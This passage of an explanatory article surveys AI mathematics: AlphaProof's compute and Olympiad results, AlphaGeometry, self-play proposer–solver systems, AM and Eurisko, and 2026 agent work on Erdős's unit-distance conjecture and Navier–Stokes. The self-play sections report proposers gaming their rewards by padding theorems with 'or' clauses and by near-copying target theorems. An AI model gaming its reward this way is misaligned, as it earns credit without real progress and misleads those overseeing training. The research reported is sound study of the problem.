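| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 |
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, per problem | 500 |

Translating the problems took more computing than learning to solve them. Test-time learning takes 500 TPU-days per problem, so using it on 244 problems, the size of one standard test, would also take more computing than the main training. It makes sense for a few problems that someone badly wants to solve, the same trade-off Jones measured in Hex.

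Kripner and Straka roughly estimate that NanoProof used about 17,000 times less computing in total than AlphaProof used for its main reinforcement learning alone. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the same 244 problems, with 16 attempts at each. These problems are the second half of MiniF2F, a collection of 488 problems from school olympiads and undergraduate courses. A modest amount of computing is therefore enough to solve many problems of this kind, although NanoProof is not yet good enough for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

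### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each over two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of the three was the hardest in the contest, solved by only five of the 609 contestants. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they earned full marks on four problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point below the threshold for a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the solutions.

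The programs did not compete under contest conditions. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, and experts had translated all the problems into formal language by hand. Their score was at silver-medal level, but it is little evidence of how well AlphaProof would have done in the contest's nine hours.

AlphaProof also had help with finding answers. Four of the six problems asked contestants to find an answer, such as all pairs of numbers with a certain property, before proving it correct. Lean can check a proof that (1, 1) is the only such pair, but someone has to suggest (1, 1) first. Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), an online thread for readers of the paper, quotes the paper's description of this step. DeepMind's team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro some hand-written examples and the ability to run programs, then had it produce hundreds of candidate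 answers. The right answer was among them in all four cases, and proof search could then try to prove or disprove the candidates. So the guesses came from a general language model that had learned largely from human writing.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* claims a substantial improvement over earlier systems on older competition problems. Nature Asia reports that its authors also acknowledge AlphaProof's limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. The combinatorics result is consistent with this, but two problems are too few to show that AlphaProof is weak at combinatorics in general.

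### AlphaGeometry's division of labour

Geometry proofs often depend on adding something to the figure. For example, to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add the midpoint M of BC. The triangles ABM and ACM then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal. Each deduction after the choice of M is routine. Thinking of M is difficult because one could add infinitely many points, and most of them are useless.

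AlphaGeometry divides the work between a deduction engine and a language model. The engine uses a database of geometric rules and algebra to derive what follows from the points already in the figure. If that doesn't prove the theorem, the model proposes an auxiliary point, and the engine starts again with the larger figure. The model chooses from unlimited options, as the tactic-writing network does in AlphaProof, but it has to make far fewer choices because the engine handles everything else.

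The Olympiad problem asked for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI such that the angle AEB is a right angle, which created several pairs of similar triangles from which the result followed. The program needed 19 seconds once it had the formal statement. DeepMind based the language model on Gemini but trained it from scratch on synthetic data (examples generated by a program), using about ten times as much as for the original AlphaGeometry. The new engine was also about a hundred times faster. According to Google DeepMind, these changes together let the program solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53%.

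That figure is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the language model contributes. Jiang and colleagues list geometry provers that use deduction rules, algebra, or the methods of the mathematician Wu Wenjun, with no neural network. Like AlphaGeometry, these provers accept only a restricted geometric language. This restriction makes it possible to automate most of the reasoning, but it also makes success in geometry weak evidence about mathematics in general.

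### From AlphaProof to the provers of 2026

AlphaProof had predecessors as early as 1956, when Newell and Simon described a program that used rules of thumb to search for proofs in symbolic logic. Holophrasm (2016) already combined a neural network with an AND-OR search, in a proof language called Metamath. GPT-f (2020) found 23 proofs shorter than the known ones, and the maintainers of Metamath's main library accepted them. AlphaProof's advance was largely in scale, which its millions of machine-translated problems made possible.

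Many later provers use a large language model to write a complete proof as text, which Lean then checks, instead of playing the game move by move. Kripner and Straka report that Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 88.1% of the problems in the test half of MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, and that Seed-Prover, which makes heavy use of Lean's feedback, solves 99.6%. BFS-Prover-V2 still searches step by step and reaches 95.1% when a general language model plans the proof. These systems build on large pretrained models, whose initial training alone can take about a thousand times as much computing as all of NanoProof. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small model with a good search would do as well on an equal budget.

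Other systems are agents that alternate between ordinary mathematical reasoning and Lean. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes three of them. Aristotle suggests lemmas (intermediate results) informally and searches for formal proofs. Hilbert breaks a difficult claim into smaller ones and breaks those up again if necessary. Numina-Lean-Agent gives a general coding agent access to Lean and a way to look up theorems. Some general models work without Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language.

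By autumn 2026, the standard tests could no longer distinguish between the best formal provers. PutnamBench contains 672 problems in Lean from the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), the leaderboard on 30 September listed four entries that reported solving all 672 when given the answers to prove: Aleph Prover, Humanfia, one from NEAR AI that uses the language model DeepSeek V4, and one from Forall. Midas Prover reported solving all 672 without the answers, which is harder, so it has the strongest claim to first place. The developers report these scores themselves, and the problems are old and public. Wieser writes that the AlphaProof team released its Putnam proofs only as PDFs because of concerns that solutions would leak. Solutions in the training data may therefore have contributed to the perfect scores, even though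 every proof is valid.

### What people still supply

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, but these provers have needed more than the rules of logic. Much of what goes into AlphaProof's training loop comes from people, although no person marks the proofs. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) describes AlphaProof as teaching itself "without human intervention", which is accurate only for the loop itself.

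The network has to learn from human mathematics, code and proofs before its attempts succeed often enough to be useful. It also depends on Mathlib, which now holds more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. A theorem about derivatives can't be stated in Lean until someone has defined a derivative. A prover that can cite known theorems also doesn't have to start each proof from the axioms. DeepMind said in its announcement that AlphaProof would not have been possible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib. Olympiad problems need only fairly elementary concepts, but research often uses ones that Mathlib lacks. Some newer agents write the missing definitions themselves. One of these, Theo, tests a definition by trying to prove simple facts that should follow from it.

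The problems also come from people. AlphaProof's 80 million training statements were derived from about a million problems in ordinary language, and the variants it generated during the Olympiad were all based on questions the organisers had set.

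## Programs that set their own problems

AlphaProof's problems came from people, because a proof checker can't supply the next challenge as an opponent does in Go. A mathematics program without human problems usually gets its questions from a second program, or writes them itself in a second role.

The proposer writes a problem, the solver attempts it several times, and a verifier checks each attempt. Training then makes the solver's correct answers more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write problems like the ones that earned it a reward. The proposer's reward is difficult to choose, because the proposer could set impossible problems if it were rewarded whenever the solver failed, or keep setting trivial ones such as 1 + 1 if it were rewarded whenever the solver succeeded.

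### A reward for the right difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a simple compromise. If *s* is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

At a success rate of 0 the reward is 0, because the problem may be impossible and the solver has no correct attempt to learn from. At a rate of 1 the reward is also 0, because the solver can already do the problem reliably. At 0.5 the reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The solver then has both successes and failures, so training can favour whatever distinguished the successes.

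The formula gives the most reward to problems the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderately difficult ones. With eight attempts per problem, a single success earns the proposer the highest possible reward, 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The proposer can also get this reward by luck, because a solver with a 1% chance of success at each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 8% of the time, usually exactly once. The formula also measures only how hard a problem is for the current solver, not whether it is worth solving.

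### Starting from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, the closest mathematical equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, which learns from axioms. Its language model starts with random numbers and is not trained on human text. The researchers gave it the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, and a proof language called Peano. Unlike Lean, Peano can list every legal move at each step. An untrained model would write gibberish, so Minimo only lets it choose symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. The resulting statements always have a meaning, though they may be false.

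In each of five rounds, Minimo writes 200 statements, tries to prove them with a tree search like AlphaZero's, and trains on the results. It rates a proof as harder when the model assigned its steps a lower probability. It labels the hardest tenth "hard" and the easiest half "trivial", so that the model learns to write statements of a requested difficulty.

At first, Minimo could prove only 10–20% of its statements, which left little to learn from. Poesia and colleagues therefore also trained it on failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and Minimo can then train as if that had been the goal. With this method, the proofs of Minimo's own statements grew longer in all three subjects, whereas without it the provable statements became easy and stayed easy.

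| Subject | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Minimo also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen and it had not trained on: 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final version proved that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1 for all natural numbers, which requires induction on the correct variable. So a program can learn some real mathematics without human examples, although these theorems are beginners' exercises.

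The statements Minimo set itself were less impressive. In group theory, multiplying by *e* changes nothing, like multiplying an ordinary number by 1, and multiplying by *g*⁻¹ undoes multiplying by *g*. One early statement was *e* = *e*. In the last round, the statement with the longest proof, at nine steps, was that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))). Under that assumption, the right-hand side is *e* multiplied by itself several times, so both sides equal *e* and the proof gives no insight into groups.

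Poesia and colleagues say this is because Minimo never adds a theorem to its library. Every proof starts from the axioms, and proofs without intermediate results can be exponentially longer than proofs with them. Minimo therefore could not prove deep theorems, and its proposer made statements harder mostly by making them longer.

### Pretrained models and "zero data"

Later systems avoid Minimo's slow start by using models already trained on human text. In the Self-play Theorem Prover (Dong and Ma, *STP*, 2025), a pretrained language model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer starts from theorems the system has already proved and learns from earlier conjectures that the solver could barely prove.

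STP generated 51.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) while training in Lean, and proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection. The previous best was 13.1%, from a method that alternates between writing proofs and training on the correct ones, without inventing new problems. Setting its own problems helped a great deal where the solver already had some success, but STP solved only 8 of the 644 hard competition problems then in PutnamBench, with 3,200 attempts at each.

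*Absolute Zero* replaces theorems with small computer programs. For a program that doubles a number, the solver may have to predict the output for the input 3, find an input that gives 6, or write the program after seeing that 1 gives 2 and 3 gives 6. The proposer doesn't have to supply the answers, because running the program produces them. The system discards proposals that crash, use unsafe functions, or give different results on two runs. Its only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged.

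The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the self-play stage. The main experiments start from two versions of Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, already trained on a large amount of human text and code. Self-play raised the average score of the version specialised in code from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of programming and mathematics. The best comparable model trained on human problems scored 48.6. In mathematics alone, however, the self-taught model scored 39.1, while a model trained on 484,000 human examples scored 45.8.

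The improvement also depended on the starting model. The Qwen coding models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points, whereas Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, gained only 3.2. This suggests that self-play mostly builds on what a model learned earlier, though the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

The proposer's training contributed little of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. A later rerun in *CompassPlay* (2026) showed even less benefit for mathematics. Training the solver alone raised the average mathematics score from 40.5 to 48.0, compared with 47.7 when the proposer was also trained with the *Absolute Zero* reward. Programming scores improved slightly with that reward, from 55.0 to 56.9. The solver-only result comes from a single run, but both experiments suggest that practice mattered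 more than learning which problems to set.

### Convoluted problems, copies and plateaus

A proposer and solver tend to stall, though in principle they could keep improving each other indefinitely. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained for much longer than earlier projects to find out why they stall. They started all parts of their system from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained on human text and then through extensive practice in Lean. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, mostly machine translations of human problems. For each theorem not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier problem.

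When its reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer eventually learned to write long statements full of the word "or". For example, a natural theorem is that if *x*² = 4, then *x* = 2 or *x* = −2. Adding "or *x* > 50" to the conclusion keeps the theorem true but gives the solver more to sort through. The share of problems with such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could solve many of these problems and received plenty of reward, but it improved little on the targets.

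Bailey and colleagues added a Guide, a copy of the original model that scores each problem for relevance to its target and for clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score, so a convoluted problem earns little even if its difficulty is right. This kept the proposer's statements about as short as the targets. The team based the Guide's instructions on flaws they found in generated problems during a long trial run, so the instructions reflect human judgement of what makes a good problem.

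The resulting system eventually solved more of the targets than a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 almost a hundred times larger, but the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one made about 1,600 over 200 rounds of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is a fairer comparison. Bailey and colleagues estimate from the training curves that their system's eventual solve rate is 7% higher. The Guide accounts for little of this gain, since the estimated rate is 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it. Giving the proposer unproved targets to work from seems to have mattered more. With neither targets nor Guide, the proposer still found plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

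An untrained proposer avoids convoluted problems but leads to a different plateau, because the solver soon masters everything the proposer tends to write. Training can also plateau when the solver's answers lose variety. One training method made the answers so uniform that the solver solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had almost no reward to learn from.

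Proposers also lose variety. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when they start from diverse theorems. *CompassPlay* tries to steer the proposer by basing its reward on what a problem would teach the solver. Training on any problem changes the solver's adjustable numbers in some direction. The method computes this direction for a proposed problem and for a set of reference problems, then rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The reward is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two problems that the solver solves equally often can therefore earn different rewards.

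In a programming experiment with a pretrained Qwen model, the reference was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. The average mathematics score reached 50.4, compared with 47.7 with the *Absolute Zero* reward. In Lean, with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the reference was the proof of a theorem, and the proposer was shown the theorem. It learned to copy the theorem, often changing only the variable names, and by round 75 near-copies made up 96% of the problems eligible for reward. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying. After 150 rounds, the corrected system had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 with a plain difficulty reward. Each system was run only once, so this difference is too small to mean much, although the corrected system reached 2,010 with 40% less computing.

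A theoretical result shows why counting theorems is not enough. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network, linking two theorems if they are about equally hard for every prover of a given kind. They prove that if the network is well connected, and training works as they assume, the number of theorems a prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of training rounds. But those theorems could all be increasingly complicated sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of those the prover can prove. By this measure, a prover that can prove six theorems spread over two regions of the network can score higher than one that can prove six in a single region.

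### AM and Eurisko

Programs that choose their own mathematics are much older than language models. Doug Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that began with elementary concepts and looked for new ones. He gave it a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, which suggested what to try and scored the results for usefulness and interest. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Applied to how many divisors numbers have, this rule leads to those with only two, the primes. AM also produced the conjecture that every whole number greater than 1 has a unique factorisation into primes. It used examples and its rules to assess its conjectures, but didn't prove them.

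After this start, AM stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown's 1984 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Heuristics that work well for sets and simple arithmetic may be of little use in number theory.

Lenat and Brown attributed AM's early success to the fact that it stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new ones by changing the code. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes often produced something meaningful. For example, a program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then their second items, and so on. If the comparison of items is removed, the program only tests whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number.

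Eurisko, Lenat's next program, was supposed to discover heuristics in the same way. But heuristics are not so closely related to Lisp, and small changes to the code of a good heuristic nearly always made it useless. Lenat had to design a new language for heuristics before Eurisko made progress. Its best-known success was in the 1981 tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Eurisko won easily with principles it had discovered itself, though according to the journalist George Johnson it had "some help" from Lenat.

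The promise for mathematics did not last. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. Without such studies, it is hard to know how much of AM's mathematics came from its search and how much from Lenat's choice of rules.

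Lenat and Brown's explanation may also apply to newer systems. Minimo can generate any well-formed statement, but most small changes to a statement in its language produce nothing of interest. A pretrained model has learned from statements that people thought worth writing down, so its variations are more likely to be meaningful, as AM's were in Lisp. One such system, described in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), rediscovered a research-level theorem by alternating between conjectures and proofs. This is promising, but the theorem or related work may have been in the model's training data. The paper lists deeper conjectures as future work.

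### Which true statements are worth proving

Most true statements are uninteresting. Arithmetic alone contains endless facts like 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and Lean's kernel accepts them just as it accepts Pythagoras' theorem. A program that sets its own problems therefore needs a way to measure how interesting a statement is. The main candidates are compression, surprise and usefulness in later proofs, but each gives a wrong answer in some simple cases.

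A theorem compresses knowledge if it lets us write down the same facts more briefly. For example, a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. Since *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, 5,050 entries are enough. Minimo's nine-step theorem saves nothing in this way, so it rightly scores low on compression. But scoring by compression undervalues a striking counterexample. In 1769, Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, found in 1966, disproved this after nearly two centuries, but it shortens hardly any other mathematics.

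Surprise explains the value of that equation better. A result is surprising if the program gave it a low probability beforehand. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, so a program that had checked those cases might confidently predict a prime for *n* = 40. The result is actually 1,681, or 41 × 41, which is a useful warning about trusting patterns. But a program that can't predict the digits of π would give any particular run of ten digits a chance of one in ten billion. Every such run would therefore count as extremely surprising, though almost none are interesting. Minimo's measure of difficulty has a similar weakness, since it rates a proof by how improbable its steps were, and padding a statement can make its proof improbable.

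Usefulness is easier to observe, because a program can count how many later proofs use a theorem or measure how much it shortens them. The theorem that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1 scores well, since it helps to prove that the order of addition doesn't matter. But *n* + 0 = *n* also scores well because it is so widely used, though almost nobody finds it interesting. Fermat's Last Theorem appears in relatively few later proofs, yet mathematicians value it, partly for the methods they developed to prove it. Usefulness also takes time to show, whereas a proposer needs its reward soon after it writes a problem.

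Usefulness also depends on which later proofs count. A lemma that simplifies long products of *e* will be very useful to a program that keeps writing statements like Minimo's. A system called SOAR avoids this by training a copy of the solver on a batch of proposed problems, then measuring how much better the copy does on a separate set of reference problems. This directly tests whether the problems help the solver learn, but it is slow. In the rerun by *CompassPlay*, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of the cosine method took 95. The reference problems in that rerun came from a human collection, as did the targets of Bailey and colleagues, so people still chose what the systems' exercises were for.

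## Language-model agents working on open mathematical problems

Most of the programs described so far worked on problems with known answers or on exercises they made themselves. For the best-known mathematical results of 2026, people instead gave a general language model an unsolved problem and let it work for a long time.

The language model is trained on text that includes much published mathematics, and then by reinforcement learning. It writes out an idea in ordinary mathematical language, works through the calculations, and tries something else if the idea fails, whereas AlphaProof builds a search tree. Developers can extend the work by running the model as an agent, in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter, and by having many agents send one another messages. Often, a model translates the argument into Lean code only after it is finished. Working in ordinary language lets the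 agents use concepts that Lean's library lacks, but a mistake can go unnoticed until the translation.

### The unit-distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The underlying problem is to place a given number of points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which form 8 such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

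Erdős found that a grid with much smaller spacing does better. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 and 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1. Distances with even more neighbours need larger grids, so the gain grows very slowly. With *n* points, Erdős's grids give about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance 1 for some constant *c*, and the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

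The model found arrangements that do. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Will Sawin of Princeton University puts the gain at roughly 1% for each doubling of the number of points, or an exponent of about 1.014. The problem remains unsolved because the best upper limit, an exponent of 4/3 from 1984, would allow a gain of 26% per doubling.

The points of a square grid correspond to complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model used richer number systems, which form grids in higher dimensions, and mapped these grids back onto the plane. It kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. The natural approach is to choose one number system and take larger and larger pieces of it, but Sawin says that only reproduces Erdős's bound.

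Mathematicians disagreed about how original this was. Timothy Gowers, who had marked AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. The number theorist Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have original ideas and carry them out. But the number theory had been standard for decades, and only its use on this problem was new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told *Scientific American* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

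Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explains why people had missed the construction. To find it, they would have had to spend serious time on the problem, doubt Erdős's conjecture, think of generalising his grid to other number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory, and few people met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes that the experts who studied the model's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Her claim is easier to believe now that the answer is known, but it is consistent with Bloom's explanation. If both are right, the model's advantages were its wide knowledge and its sustained work on an unlikely idea.

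Gowers at first took the announcement to mean that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. A counterexample can come from patient trial and error, but he thought a proof would have needed deep insight.

The OpenAI team did little before the model started beyond choosing the conjecture and asking whether Erdős was right. People did more afterwards, when nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, shortened it and made it more general. Bloom says the original was already valid. Wood found similar ideas in earlier papers that the model had not credited. The outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they were better able to judge the proof than how the model arrived at it.

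### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The larger result came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time, *p* is the pressure, and ν is the viscosity, or internal friction. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right-hand side adds up the causes of that acceleration, which are pressure differences, friction with the surrounding fluid, and an external force *f*, such as stirring. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u·∇)u contains the velocity twice, so motion can reinforce itself and small swirls can grow, while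 viscosity tends to smooth them out.

The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up or a singularity. Real fluids can't do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations no longer described the fluid. Clay's official problem offers four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no external force always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D say that a smooth flow can break down in those same two settings, and they allow a smooth external force.

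OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching as it shrinks and speeds up. Its speed grows without bound, but its energy stays finite. For example, if a ball of fluid shrinks to half its width while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit volume rises fourfold, so its total energy halves.

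A blow-up is easy to arrange if any force is allowed. One can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equations, and choose the force *f* that balances them. Normally this force becomes infinite too. It is difficult to find a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

### The route that was already open

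Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had worked out most of a strategy for doing this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method as combining infinitely many layers, each of them a solution without a singularity. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that each new layer is a small, localised ripple, finer than the ones before. The coarser motion amplifies this ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates the flow and can amplify the next one. The fine ripples barely affect the coarse motion, which makes the process easier to control.

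By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this approach to prove that a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up. But their total force was not smooth, even though the force each layer needed was. A simpler example is the sum of the waves cos(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each wave is smooth, and their heights shrink quickly enough for the sum to exist. But their slopes don't shrink, because each wave is half as high as the last and oscillates twice as fast, and the sum has no definite slope anywhere.

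Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year using several language models to try to remove this obstacle. In August 2026, they obtained a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force and checked it in Lean. Buckmaster called the first version that a model wrote the most horrendous proof he had ever read. They were still making the proof readable when OpenAI began its own effort.

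### How the agents worked

OpenAI says it heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of Clay's problems. It had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and decided to test it on all the still-open Clay problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message only agents in their own group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove statements A and B while others tried to prove C and D.

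One of the supposedly easier problems was whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without external force. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a proof that they can, which surprised OpenAI's researchers. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the Clay problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave those agents the Euler proof. They also replaced the model with a further trained version when one became available. After groups of agents had explored different approaches for some time, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

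The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The manuscript is 166 pages long, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026).

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million per agent if 10,000 ran throughout. Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars. Willison, a software developer, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. OpenAI's cost to run the internal model may be higher or lower. In The New York Times' *OpenAI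 says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the process very expensive but added that such costs tend to fall.

### What people contributed

As far as OpenAI's account shows, no one had to supply the steps of the proof while the agents were working. But people chose the problems and the versions of each, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and decided when to move ideas between groups, though Codex summarised the ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

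It is hard to tell how much these decisions mattered. The successful group had received guidance, and OpenAI did not report a comparison in which the same agents worked on Navier–Stokes without the Euler proof or the shared ideas.

The human contribution also includes published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, on which both AI-assisted teams relied heavily, according to Quanta Magazine. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story. A self-taught system like AlphaZero would have had to invent their approach, along with the rest of the theory of fluids.

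### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. In an accompanying statement, Buckmaster alleged that news of their progress had reached OpenAI and led it to focus on the forced version of the problem. Few mathematicians had worked on that version. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most leave out the force when stating the problem because they expected the answer to be the same with or without it.

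Buckmaster was also worried about his drafts, which he and Alpöge had kept in Codex. He says Bubeck told him that the model had not looked at user data, but that Bubeck didn't answer when asked whether it had been trained on any. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and is not accusing it of doing so. He alleges that OpenAI offered to let him write up the Navier–Stokes result as sole author, and that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out because he worked for a competitor.

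OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so after finishing it contacted them to propose a joint announcement recognising their priority. It does recognise their priority for the forced Euler result. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck told the press briefing that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

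OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, it later said that an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

The similar method is weak evidence of copying, because Clay's statement of the problem includes the forced version and the agents could have found the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in their copy of the internet. The timing looks more suspicious, but OpenAI's account explains it too, since a rumour that someone had solved a Clay problem would be reason enough to try. Outsiders can't check an internal investigation of training data, so they can't settle that part of the dispute. Nobody disputes that the rumour helped OpenAI by suggesting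 that these problems might be within reach, before the company had spent millions of dollars on them.

### The prize and the version without a force

The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be deliberately unhurried. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians. The review includes confirming that the Lean code states Clay's problem correctly and matches the paper. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

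On the same day, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter warning that the race to solve famous problems could harm the field. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. By that standard, a correct answer that taught mathematicians little would be a small achievement, though the medallists did not dispute the proof.

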